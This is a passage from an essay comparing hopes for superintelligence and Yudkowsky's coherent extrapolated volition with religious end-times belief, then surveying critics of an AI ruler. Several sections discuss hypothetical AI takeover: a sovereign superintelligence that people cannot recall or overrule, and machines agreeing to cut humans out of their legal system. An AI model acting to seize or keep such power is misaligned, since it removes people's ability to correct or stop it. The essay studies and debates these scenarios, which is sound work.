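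In Lindsey's account, believers disappear almost without warning and receive new bodies that never age or hurt. Everyone else lives through the seven-year Tribulation. A leader called the Antichrist brings peace and prosperity at first, then declares himself God, and all-out war follows. Christ returns, destroys his enemies and rules for a thousand years over a peaceful earth where even reptiles stop eating meat. After one last rebellion, Christ takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and puts them back together as a new heaven and earth.

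Cole-Turner, a theologian, compares this with the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor at Google who expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and the Singularity to arrive by 2045. Kurzweil predicts that people will be able to upload their minds into machines and live indefinitely, and that intelligence will spread from Earth until it fills the universe. He also discusses a speculation that civilizations that fill their region of space then create a new universe and leave this one, which reminded Cole-Turner of the Rapture.

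Cole-Turner says that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect enormous changes within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. They disagree about what humans contribute. Lindsey thinks people can do little except decide whether to accept Jesus, and that technology mostly makes things worse. Kurzweil thinks human technology starts the process, although superhuman intelligence then takes over. Kurzweil's godlike intelligence arrives at the end of history, whereas the Christian God was there from the beginning. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists.

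The three shared features don't make something a religion. In 1961 the American government planned to land people on the moon within a decade, in stages that its engineers had worked out in advance. That plan had all three features, and it succeeded. Lindsey and Kurzweil differ from the engineers in the size of their promise, since both expect the end of death and the remaking of the universe. A larger promise needs better evidence, whether it is religious or secular.

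### Whether the idea came from Christianity

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argues that the hope of uploading minds into machines comes from Jewish and Christian beliefs that pervade Western culture, even though most people who hold this hope reject God. He calls it "Apocalyptic AI" and finds it mainly in popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

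Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, define Apocalyptic AI by four beliefs. The first is that the world is divided, with mind, machine and software on one side and body, biology and hardware on the other. The second is that people are alienated because their brains learn slowly and their bodies die. The third is that a glorious new world of computation will end this alienation, and the fourth is that humans will enter that world by leaving their bodies behind. Geraci compares Apocalyptic AI with ancient texts such as Revelation and 4 Ezra, in which the division is between good and evil, God establishes the new kingdom, and the saved receive glorified bodies to live in it.

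Geraci's best evidence that religion shapes these hopes comes from Japan, which has many robots but a different religious history. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them, and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Japanese writers could therefore treat a robot as sacred without expecting it to rescue anyone from the body, as Geraci's theory predicts. However, Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and two countries are a small sample.

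Similarly, the historian David Noble traced the "religion of technology" to a strain of Christianity that saw technology as a way to reverse the effects of the Fall, according to an article quoted in The New Atlantis. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who criticizes transhumanism from a Jewish perspective, called transhumanism a "secularist faith" in the title of a 2012 essay. But the theologian Noreen Herzfeld found that hopes for a posthuman future conflict with most of what Christianity promises. If she is right, the idea has changed a great deal from its Christian origins.

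Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks Geraci tells only part of the history. Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", and Ali asks who "we" are. Ali's history starts with the Crusades, long before the eugenics that Gebru and Torres describe. One of its main figures is Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who prophesied a coming age and identified the Muslim ruler Saladin with the Antichrist. Christopher Columbus held views derived from Joachim's and hoped to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule. Ali argues that Western Christians formed their identity against a Muslim enemy, and that this identity later became a racial one. He suggests that the fear of extinction by AI is a new form of an old fear that white people are losing control of the world, and that talk of this risk is a strategy,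 perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping them in charge.

Geraci welcomed the criticism and, with Robinson, called it a "powerful remonstrance". Ali argues persuasively that a history of Christian ideas about the end of the world is incomplete without the Crusades and the conquest of the Americas. His claim about strategy is much weaker, because his evidence is that the people who hold these beliefs are overwhelmingly white, male and Western, which would also be true of many groups with no such strategy. A superintelligence that killed everyone would also kill the people Ali wants to defend, so they have as much reason as anyone to want to know whether the danger is real.

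Geraci wants the public to be able to debate the religious claims in these books whether or not the predictions come true. He doesn't claim that a religious origin makes a forecast false. He writes mostly about Moravec and Kurzweil, whose main hope is to escape the body. CEV doesn't depend on that hope, so citing Geraci isn't enough to show that CEV came from Christianity.

### Fear of death and the need for meaning

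A belief can serve the same purpose as a religion without descending from one. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues that the technology industry keeps reusing religious ideas because humans evolved them to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. He thinks people who can't accept that they are mortal and have little control over their lives may prefer a grand story in which powerful forces take an interest in them.

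Epstein's clearest example is Way of the Future, a church that the self-driving car engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the American tax authorities for the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. Levandowski closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining money, more than $172,000, to a civil rights fund. In 2023 he announced that he was reviving it with a "couple thousand people". Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who regards the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity as the same thing.

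Epstein thinks a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk has been more influential than Levandowski's church. A user named Roko suggested on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's website, that a future superintelligence might torture people who had heard about it and failed to help create it. Epstein calls this "AI hell". Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and said that it had psychologically harmed some readers. Their terror supports Epstein's point about anxiety, but the ban weakens the comparison with a church, because the community's founder suppressed the idea of hell. Epstein also acknowledges that many people who discuss such scenarios may be half joking.

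The word "religion" can also be applied too broadly. Epstein writes in Nautilus' *Is technology worthy of our faith* that if technology is a religion, it has become the dominant faith of our time. But people check their phones constantly for many reasons, and most don't expect salvation from a phone.

In *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, an August opinion piece in the *Washington Post*, Geoff Shullenberger (2026) focuses more on meaning than on death. He writes that the technology industry used to be concerned with means. At the 1964 World's Fair, for example, IBM presented AI as a tool for solving problems in a modern secular society. When the industry turned to AI, it became concerned with ultimate ends. His main example of this change is Yudkowsky, who wrote as a teenager that the pursuit of superintelligence was "the Interim Meaning of Life".

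This is a fair description of the teenage essay, in which superintelligence is the goal and people's purpose is to bring it about. By 2004 Yudkowsky had nearly reversed this view. Under CEV, the machine's only purpose is to carry out what people would want, and it is given no authority to decide what is good. Someone could still find the meaning of life in building such a machine, as people do in medicine or politics, but the proposal doesn't require it.

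According to *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026), the Vatican cautioned in 2025 against putting artifacts in the place of God, and Pope Leo XIV warned in 2026 against relying on an AI oracle. Worshipping something that people have made is traditionally called idolatry. That accusation fits Levandowski, who wants to worship a machine, better than it fits CEV, because Yudkowsky didn't want people to worship the machine or even ask it for advice. A believer might reply that giving a machine final authority over the world puts it in God's place, whether or not anyone prays to it.

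The comparison with religious belief doesn't settle whether a superintelligence can be built or would be good. Fear of death also motivates cancer researchers and people who buy smoke alarms. But if fear makes people believe things, they have a reason to look harder at the evidence for anything that would relieve that fear.

### Immanentizing the eschaton

The eschaton is the end of history, when Christians expect God to judge the world and put it right. To "immanentize" it is to try to bring it about inside history, by human effort. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin used the idea in the mid-twentieth century to explain Marxism and fascism. He argued that these movements had turned the last judgment from an act of God into a political program.

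In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Nils Gilman (2026) applies this to AI companies. He thinks a small group of insiders believe they are overseeing a technical process that will soon bring about a final judgment on humanity, and that whether they expect abundance or extinction makes little difference. Gilman had just interviewed Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who finds it silly to think AI will either make everyone immortal or kill everyone, with nothing in between. Kelly, who is religious, expects the world to improve slowly and unevenly, with new problems at every step.

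Of all the religious comparisons, Voegelin's bears most directly on government. A ruler who thinks history is about to end in paradise may see little reason to compromise with opponents or leave anything for the next generation to change. Torres saw roughly this danger in the history of utopian movements. It is also a fair worry about any sovereign superintelligence that its builders start without a way to recall it.

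The comparison fits some proposals better than others. Yudkowsky hoped that people would live under CEV for a while and then replace it with their own votes, and Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that keep revising their values. Neither describes a final state of the world. But Marxists also expected the dictatorship of the proletariat to be a stage on the way to something freer.

Gilman's evidence about the companies points partly to competition rather than religious belief. He describes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another colleague, said that companies keep building because of competitive pressure. Each company fears that a less careful rival will build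 superintelligence first. Arms races follow the same logic, and governments with no belief in the end times have often engaged in them.

### Comparing CEV with the Rapture

The scholars of religion mostly compare the Rapture with Kurzweil's Singularity. CEV is a plan for what a machine should do, so it needs a separate comparison.

Lindsey took Jesus's words about "this generation" to refer to the people who saw the founding of Israel in 1948, and concluded that all the events of the end times could happen within 40 years or so. That period ended around 1988. Cole-Turner notes that the first Christians had also expected the dead to rise within a few decades, and changed their beliefs as the generations passed. Secular forecasters have had the same trouble. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal mining and predicted that by 2025 technological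 progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". CEV can't be wrong about a date in this way, because it describes what to do with a superintelligence whenever someone knows how to build one.

People who believe in the Rapture think nobody can stop it, and some believers in the Singularity think the same about the Singularity. Fisher and Severini distinguish these believers from people who think a transformation by AI is only likely. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote that the Singularity was more certain than the technical steps that would lead to it. Bostrom, by contrast, made it depend on whether present trends continue and whether superintelligence is possible. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) depends on even more, because someone also has to decide to build it and get the engineering right.

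The likeness is closer when it comes to an outside savior. Christ comes from heaven, while people would build the machine, and Yudkowsky said he didn't want humanity to hand its destiny to an external god. But once the machine was running, people might be as unable to overrule it as they are to overrule Christ in Lindsey's account. Cole-Turner makes a similar point about Kurzweil, since in his scheme the human role shrinks as soon as the superhuman intelligence takes over. (Luck uses the same likeness to argue that anyone who objects to a friendly superintelligence's power should object to God's as well.)

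The Rapture is only for believers, and everyone else is left to the Tribulation. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would count the wishes of every living person equally, including people who had never heard of it or hated the idea, and early believers would get no advantage. The nearest thing to damnation in the CEV literature is Cederborg's case in which 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and Yudkowsky treated that as a flaw to fix. A few programmers would still be a chosen group in another sense, because they would decide how the machine extrapolates everyone's wishes.

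Both visions include an end to death. Lindsey's believers receive bodies that don't decay, and Yudkowsky listed aging and death among the rules of the present world that he would abolish. Under CEV, though, this would happen only if humanity's extrapolated wishes favored it, a condition most religions don't place on eternal life.

A less obvious likeness between CEV and religious belief in the end times is that both involve better versions of people. The pastor Rick Warren, whom Cole-Turner also discusses, thinks that God wants to improve people's character and will finish the job when they reach heaven or when Jesus returns. In CEV, the machine predicts what people would want if they were "more the people they wish they were". But it improves only its models of people, who stay as they are and live under decisions that their better selves would have made. Someone alarmed by this may find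 Warren's account more reassuring, because the people who live in heaven have themselves been improved.

### The "techno-Rapture" exchange of 2002

Yudkowsky had to answer this comparison before he proposed CEV. In his essay *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes described the Singularity as "a vision of techno-Rapture for secular, alienated, relatively powerless, techno-enthusiasts". He thought it appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. He also wrote that the Singularity would elevate an elite who understood technology and most likely wipe out everyone else.

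In *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that Hughes's source for the religious comparison, a 1997 paper by Bozeman, mentioned the Singularity only in passing and gave no evidence connecting it to religious hopes for a new age. He said that people who expected the Singularity had given specific technical arguments, and that Hughes had to show these were insufficient before saying that believing the conclusion took religious fervor.

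He also pointed out that people had wanted to fly, and had imagined winged angels, long before the Wright brothers built a working airplane. So he didn't think a technology's resemblance to an old myth was a reason to doubt it. He thought engineers might eventually fulfill the wish to live forever too.

On collective action, he asked what Hughes thought they were doing at the Singularity Institute, "knitting sweaters?" He said the institute's literature contradicted the claim about an elite, and that the few people who cared only about saving themselves soon ended up on the margins. He also denied that he and his colleagues ignored the dangers, saying he had probably been the most worried person in an earlier debate about runaway nanotechnology.

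Yudkowsky was right that a critic can't refute an argument by saying what it resembles, and Hughes had not dealt with the technical arguments. He was also right that believers in the Singularity were trying to do something. But founding an institute differs from the collective action Hughes cared about, in which citizens argue with each other and vote. Hughes's later complaint about enlightened despotism is in some ways the same complaint, that a small group hopes to solve humanity's problems without going through politics.

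The Wright brothers tested kites and gliders first, and a failed early flight could hurt only a few people. The builders of a sovereign superintelligence would lack this advantage. Yudkowsky's reply shows that a religious wish can become an engineering project, but not that this project would allow the same kind of trial and error.

### Whether forecasters predict their own rescue

If people believe in the Singularity because they are afraid to die, the dates they predict might reflect that fear. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to upload their brains into computers. She collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every one of them. She presented the comparison in a 1993 talk called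 "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", but never published it or kept the data.

Kelly later made it into a law, which he named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, on his blog The Technium, he proposed that most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. He and a researcher gathered all the predictions of the Singularity they could find. Even assuming that every forecaster would live to 100, only half the predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime, short of the majority his law claims.

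Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested a stricter version, in which forecasters put the arrival of AI right at the end of their own lives. Their database contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some idea of when machines would match human thinking. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. The forecaster's lifespan could be estimated for 55 predictions.

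They then subtracted the forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted year. For someone expected to live until 2020, a prediction of 2018 would score −2, which fits the law, while a prediction of 2045 would score 25. Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the expected death. If the scores had been spread evenly from −30 to 30, about nine would have done so by chance, so 12 is little sign of a cluster. An earlier count in Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* had found 6 out of 37.

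Kelly's looser version also fits the predictions poorly. A commenter on Armstrong's post took each forecaster's earliest prediction and assumed a lifespan of 80 years. On that basis, 19 of the 46 forecasters expected AI within their lifetimes.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used another test on a later version of the data, correlating forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people expected AI to arrive just in time to save them, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about 50 years and a 70-year-old about 10. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still cites Armstrong and Sotala's result as evidence against the law.

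The Singularity Institute paid for the database, and Sotala worked there, so they had a reason to prefer this result. But they published the data, and their other main finding was embarrassing for AI forecasters in general. Predictions clustered 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of who made them or when. The 16-to-25-year range contained 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones, and predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. One explanation, based on career interest rather than religious belief, is that forecasters want AI to be close enough to matter but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers.

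The comparison between experts and non-experts is unreliable, because AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* found that several AI researchers had been put in the wrong group. The test of lifespans didn't use those labels, so the error doesn't affect it. More importantly, the test concerned human-level AI, whereas Maes had looked at uploading. AI Impacts points out that uploading could save the forecaster's own life, so wishful thinking might affect predictions of it much more strongly. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that fear of death determines when people predict AI will arrive, but it doesn't settle whether that fear shapes their hopes of living forever.

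### Experiments on God and AI

Psychologists have looked for a more direct connection. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported that people were more willing to accept recommendations from AI when they were thinking about God. The paper combined experiments with data from 21 countries on the use of automated financial advisers. According to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where Cutright teaches, people normally trust other humans more than AI, but thinking about God made them more likely to prefer the AI's recommendations.

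Later experiments did not support the finding, which had suggested that religious feeling might make people readier to defer to a machine. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely, and found no effect distinguishable from zero. In four of them, the effect sizes were 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, according to FORRT's entry on the study in an atlas of replications.

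Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and said they couldn't identify why the original results had not reappeared. The title of Karataş and Cutright's (2024) *Reply to Moore et al.* suggests that the reasons may be how well participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Those could matter, but an effect that doesn't appear in five close repetitions is a poor basis for any theory about religion and AI. The original study was also about everyday recommendations, and someone who lets a program choose investments might still refuse to let it run the world.

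Another experiment tested the opposite influence, that of AI on religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes a preregistered study in which 1,400 people read about advances either in AI or in other sciences. Reading about AI lowered their religious conviction more. This would fit the view that AI competes with religion for the same role in people's lives, but also the simpler view that impressive machines make people doubt that humans are special. The study measured only a temporary change.

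### What AI's progress supports

Critics who call belief in a coming superintelligence a faith partly mean that people hold it without evidence. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, Nathalie Maréchal asked in September 2026 why people were betting the economy and the future of democracy on "cult-like beliefs". She said SpaceX's pitch to investors rested on the claim that the industry was about to create an all-knowing and all-powerful being that could solve humanity's problems. She complained that the mainstream treats AI's transformation of the world as a settled fact while ignoring the stranger beliefs behind that idea.

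The evidence that machines can become very capable is much stronger than it was when Hughes and Yudkowsky argued in 2002. Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis and the P versus NP question as examples of problems whose solution nobody could schedule, because they needed new insight as well as hard work. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. P versus NP is still open, but critics can no longer say that only faith could lead someone to expect machines to find such insights.

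Later progress in AI doesn't make earlier predictions right about their dates. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong about 1980, and someone who believed him would have made bad plans. But a forecast can be far too early and still be right about the direction of change.

Better machines are evidence for the fears as well as the hopes. Suppose someone thought in 2012 that superhuman machines had a 20 percent chance of arriving this century, and a 30 percent chance of being benevolent if they did. The chance of benevolent superhuman machines was then 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent, and the chance of ones that weren't benevolent was 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 percent. If progress in AI raises the first figure to 90 percent and doesn't change the second, the chance of the good outcome rises to 27 percent and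 the chance of the bad one to 63 percent. To think the good outcome more likely than the bad one, this person would need evidence about the machines' motives, which a mathematical proof doesn't provide. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction suggests that some of the people who know the technology best don't think they have enough of that evidence.

Even strong evidence that a superintelligence had good motives would not be enough to show that it should rule. People would admire a mathematician who was kind and had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but they would not conclude that she should govern them.

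## Objections from AI thinkers who want power kept divided

Some critics of an AI ruler fully expect machines to become powerful enough to rule. Several have built AI systems or helped fund research on the risks. They care less about where the idea of an AI ruler came from than about what would happen if someone tried it, and most favor an alternative.

### Whether one project should plan to win

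In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on a blog they shared, and their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself so fast that no one else can keep up. Yudkowsky expected a foom to give one project the option of making its AI a singleton, and he wanted a careful project to get there first.

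Hanson accepted much of this. He agreed that if a foom were coming and nobody could stop other people's attempts, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to be first with an AI whose goals were known and well chosen. He compared the situation to a dozen people around a pedestal that holds a ring of absolute power. He would grab the ring if they couldn't make a deal, someone else was about to take it, and he thought he would use it better. He added that the others might reasonably kill him before he reached it.

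His objection was to planning for this when it was unlikely. Hanson thought wars over technology could be self-fulfilling, because a total war exists as soon as any large group believes that it does. If a project announces that its AI will take over the world, other people may hear a declaration of war, however kind the AI is supposed to be. And if the AI can't in fact take over, the project has started a fight for nothing. (Andrew Critch has since raised a similar worry about AI projects that plan one decisive act on everyone's behalf.)

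Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't stabbed anyone and that he cooperated with the rest of the world whenever he went to the supermarket. He had also designed CEV partly to prevent such fights. A project that wants a libertarian AI and one that wants a social democratic AI have to compete, but both could agree to build an AI that works out what humanity wants. Hanson answered that this was still Yudkowsky's own preference for the future, and that many people would not be grateful to live under it. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who cuts a pie into equal shares when he could have kept it all. That comparison is a good answer to the charge of selfishness, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about war, because people who never agreed to let him divide the pie may still fight to stop him.

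### Whether many powers could live together

Hanson would leave the future to property, trade and competition. He wrote that in most conflicts today, the winners rarely hurt the losers much. AI projects could share information, merge, or buy shares in each other so that each gains when another succeeds. He got the last idea from the board game Imperial, in which players are bankers who lend money to the nations of the First World War. A banker whose nation is threatened can fight or buy control of the nation threatening it.

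He expected property to protect people even after machines had overtaken them. He thought the machines would probably respect ownership of things like land and sunlight to keep the peace among themselves, and that a tiny share of such a rich economy would be plenty to live on.

Yudkowsky's best reply was that a community of AIs could agree to cut humans out of its legal system. Property rights protect the weak only while the strong would lose something by making an exception to them. Hanson himself had argued that future beings wouldn't enforce a system that gave most of their income to a few survivors from the past. He was betting that they would tolerate a small share going to humans, which is plausible but far from guaranteed.

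Yudkowsky also thought independent owners would be free to do terrible things in private, such as torturing enormous numbers of captive minds on their own computers. In the comments on his post *Singletons Rule OK*, someone suggested that a hundred neighbors could point lasers at the torturer and demand that the torture stop. Another commenter replied that if such rescues used up any resources, evolution would favor neighbors who didn't bother. When Yudkowsky asked how the neighbors would know about the torture, the first commenter said he thought a healthy society could keep track of roughly how its members used their resources.

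By then they were describing a world with common rules, inspections and enforcement. The second commenter pointed out that Bostrom would count even a shared moral code as a singleton if people reliably defended it. The first replied that, by that definition, the world already had a singleton and nobody minded. The dispute is partly over the word "singleton" and partly over whether common rules need a single agency that can overrule everyone else.

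The commenters disagreed more deeply about which mistake people could undo. One argued that a singleton can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can recall self-copying colonists once they have left for the stars. Another, Chris, preferred rival powers, even if they caused many casualties, because there would at least be periods of freedom. He thought a tyrant would eventually seize control of a singleton and never lose it. Yudkowsky replied, much as Anissimov had, that power need not corrupt a machine. That answers only part of the objection, since the tyrant Chris feared could be a human who captured the machine.

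### A bet that nobody can test first

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute as a possible recipient of donations. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reprints his first objection, which was that switching on a superintelligence built by the institute would carry a more than 90 percent chance of disaster. He held this even if the institute had a formal argument that the machine's goal was friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked the argument.

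Karnofsky saw several possible sources of error. The proof could be wrong, or its definition of safety might not match what the programmers meant. The definition might match their values exactly, but those values might turn out to be catastrophic. Or the goal could be fine but the machine's picture of the world flawed, in a way nobody would notice until the machine had already changed a great deal. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still publish faulty security proofs after decades of practice.

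Karnofsky's main premise is that complicated plans usually fail when people can't try them out and correct them. He admitted that he had no tight argument for his estimate of a 90 percent chance of failure. If the four possible errors are independent, the plan has about a 90 percent chance of failing when each part has a 56 percent chance of being right (0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 is just under 0.1). If each part is 90 percent likely to be right, the plan works about two times in three. Few people would accept a one-in-three chance of losing everything, so the objection still holds if the chance of failure is much lower than he estimated.

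The most common reply was that someone will build a superintelligence anyway, so a careful attempt that probably fails is better than leaving it to the careless. One commenter answered that a near miss might be worse than extinction, if the machine kept people alive in misery. Nobody in the discussion gave figures, but suppose a careless attempt has a 1 percent chance of a good future and otherwise kills everyone, while a careful one has an 8 percent chance of a good future and a 5 percent chance of a horrible one. The careful attempt is 7 points more likely to lead to a good future and 5 points more likely to lead to a horrible one, so it is the better choice only if the horrible future is less than 1.4 times as bad as the good one is good.

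Karnofsky preferred to build tools, which work something out and leave people to act on it, as a map program suggests a route. But people like to turn tools into agents. By 2023 programmers were running GPT in a loop so it could carry out its own plans, and companies now sell agents as products. These agents are still far from being sovereigns, because the customer can stop them.

Yudkowsky has moved closer to Karnofsky on the odds. According to Arc, he now puts the chance of doom at 99.5 percent, though he and his co-author Nate Soares still think a benevolent superintelligence may one day be possible.

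### A Buddha or a Big Brother

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was designing his own general AI, had already looked for a way to test first. In February 2004, a few months before CEV appeared, his *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) described two options with deliberately silly names.

Goertzel's "AI Big Brother" would be somewhat smarter than people and would make itself smarter only to meet an outside threat, such as an alien invasion. Its job would be to keep the human condition roughly as it is and stop anyone from building something that could end it. It would have to watch everyone, and Goertzel imagined it scanning brains worldwide for dangerous lines of thought and, in extreme cases, altering the brains of rebellious AI researchers. Otherwise it might leave people alone, perhaps in small city-states where they lived as they liked and always had enough food and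 medicine.

"AI Buddha" would rewrite itself repeatedly until it was vastly superintelligent. It would follow a principle Goertzel called Voluntary Joyous Growth, which means maximizing happiness, growth and choice. He preferred AI Buddha to Big Brother but considered it riskier, because nobody knew which goals would remain after so much rewriting. He guessed that abstract principles would last longer than specific ones like "Be nice to humans". He wanted to test this on much weaker AIs and explain the results to the public before choosing. If the experiments went badly or took too long, he granted that Big Brother might be the best available option.

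Both options rest on Goertzel's premise that technology will soon let a moderately clever person destroy all life on Earth, and that leaving humans in charge is therefore unsafe. That makes him an awkward ally for people who want power kept divided. The Buddha AI would generally respect people's choices, but if two people's choices conflicted, it would side with the one that led to more happiness and growth. Goertzel admitted that nobody could promise people they could keep living as they do now.

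Goertzel's best argument against Big Brother is that some government or faction would probably build it to serve itself. Yudkowsky could best object to the Buddha by pointing out that Goertzel picked its values. Goertzel noticed that those values (happiness, progress and individual choice) sounded rather like modern America's. He hoped that a broad group of people would make the final decision, though he was less sure than his fellow researcher Bill Hibbard that they should use an American-style democratic process.

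### Values that nobody can finish describing

Goertzel doubted that an AI should start from the average of human wishes, partly because most people wish for things he thought harmful, such as belief in God. Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and coach, goes further in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023), published in the magazine *Palladium*, and argues that no fixed set of human values exists for an AI to follow. In Perry's view, what people call their values comes from their upbringing, culture and "not a little trauma", and changes when their surroundings do.

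Perry gives the example of someone who keeps choosing harsh, judgmental friends to try to win the love of harsh parents. If a researcher asked about their values, this person would sincerely say they wanted safety and love. An AI that took those words and the person's habits at face value could make things worse. Friends have probably told the person many times to find kinder company, but the advice made no difference until something in the person changed.

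A defender of CEV could say that this is why the machine looks beyond what people say they want. But more information doesn't help in Perry's example, because the machine would have to predict how the person would grow, and people grow in different directions depending on what happens to them. Yudkowsky's idea of "spread" is a partial answer, since it has the machine hold back when an extrapolation is unpredictable. If Perry is right about how much values depend on circumstances, the machine might have to hold back nearly all the time.

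Perry would rather have AI that helps people see more of their own options. In one scenario, Jimmy comes home feeling awful and tells a chatbot diary. The chatbot asks when else he has felt this way and what those times had in common. Eventually he recognizes "I'm not worth people's time" as a habit of thought instead of a fact. The chatbot can help him do this without a theory of what is good for him or for humanity.

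A LessWrong user, the gears to ascension (2023), posted the essay there under the title *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*, and it drew some sensible replies. Another user, Viliam, liked the diary but expected its owners to abuse it. For example, a therapist from Microsoft might tell people that using Linux was a waste of time. Viliam's larger complaint was that Perry was asking people not to press a button that more and more of them could reach. Viliam also argued that even an AI that only prevented murder and torture would have to be stronger than the people who wanted to commit them.

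A third user argued that a truly benevolent ruler would immediately hand power back to people. In reply, the gears to ascension said that most attempts to build one would produce a ruler that wasn't benevolent, so it would be safer never to design an AI to rule. This resembles Karnofsky's argument, and it seems stronger than Perry's because it holds even if human values can be written down.

### Mistrust of everyone else's values

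In his 2024 essay series "Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI", Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked what makes people want so much control. He summarized his answer in a lecture at Stanford that October. He calls Yudkowsky a "deep atheist", meaning someone who trusts neither nature nor intelligence alone to produce anything good. People with this outlook may conclude that the future will go well only if the right values control all of it. Carlsmith observes that in Yudkowsky's story the humans and the dangerous AIs both want that kind of control. Carlsmith is sympathetic to much of Yudkowsky's view and does not dismiss the danger.

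Joe Carlsmith's essay "An Even Deeper Atheism" extends Yudkowsky's mistrust of AI to human beings. Yudkowsky fears that a superintelligence whose values were slightly wrong would create a future with almost nothing of value in it. But people's values differ too. If small differences become enormous when someone has unlimited power and time to reflect, you have reason to fear your neighbor's ideal future as well as the machine's. People who take this seriously will each want to win control themselves.

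Carlsmith would rather draw on the ways people already live with others whose values they don't share, including tolerance, respect for boundaries and a balance of power. He assumes that at least some of these could extend to AIs. One objection is that they developed among people of roughly equal strength, and a machine that could break the rules without consequences might do so. CEV could also count as one of these ways, since it includes everyone's wishes, but it combines them into one decision, while tolerance lets people with different values go on making different decisions.

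### Building better defenses

Some thinkers want to divide power by giving everyone a means of protection. In place of Perry's ruler, the gears to ascension proposed giving each person a copy of an AI that anyone could audit, and letting people form networks to keep each other honest. The best-known plan of this kind comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In "My techno-optimism" (2023), he called for "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. People would focus on technologies that make defense easier than attack, rather than slowing down or speeding up all technology. His examples include air filtering and vaccines against pandemics, more secure software, and better ways to check what is true.

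Buterin's argument assumes that defense can keep up with attack. If it can, nobody needs a world ruler for protection, and an AI that tries to become one will have a hard time conquering the world. Bostrom's "doomsday device" is the hardest case for his argument, because if nobody can defend against it, only surveillance and prevention are left.

Buterin acknowledged another weakness, which is that the balance some people hope for among many competing AIs may be unstable. His worry came from experience with Ethereum, whose users had cut the share of the network running on its most popular program from over 70 percent to under 45, but only because people worked at it, not because the market did it for them. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. In one version, large AI hardware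 would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. Those bodies would have far less power than a sovereign superintelligence, but for that one purpose they would act rather like a singleton.

### Complaints about prophets from inside the industry

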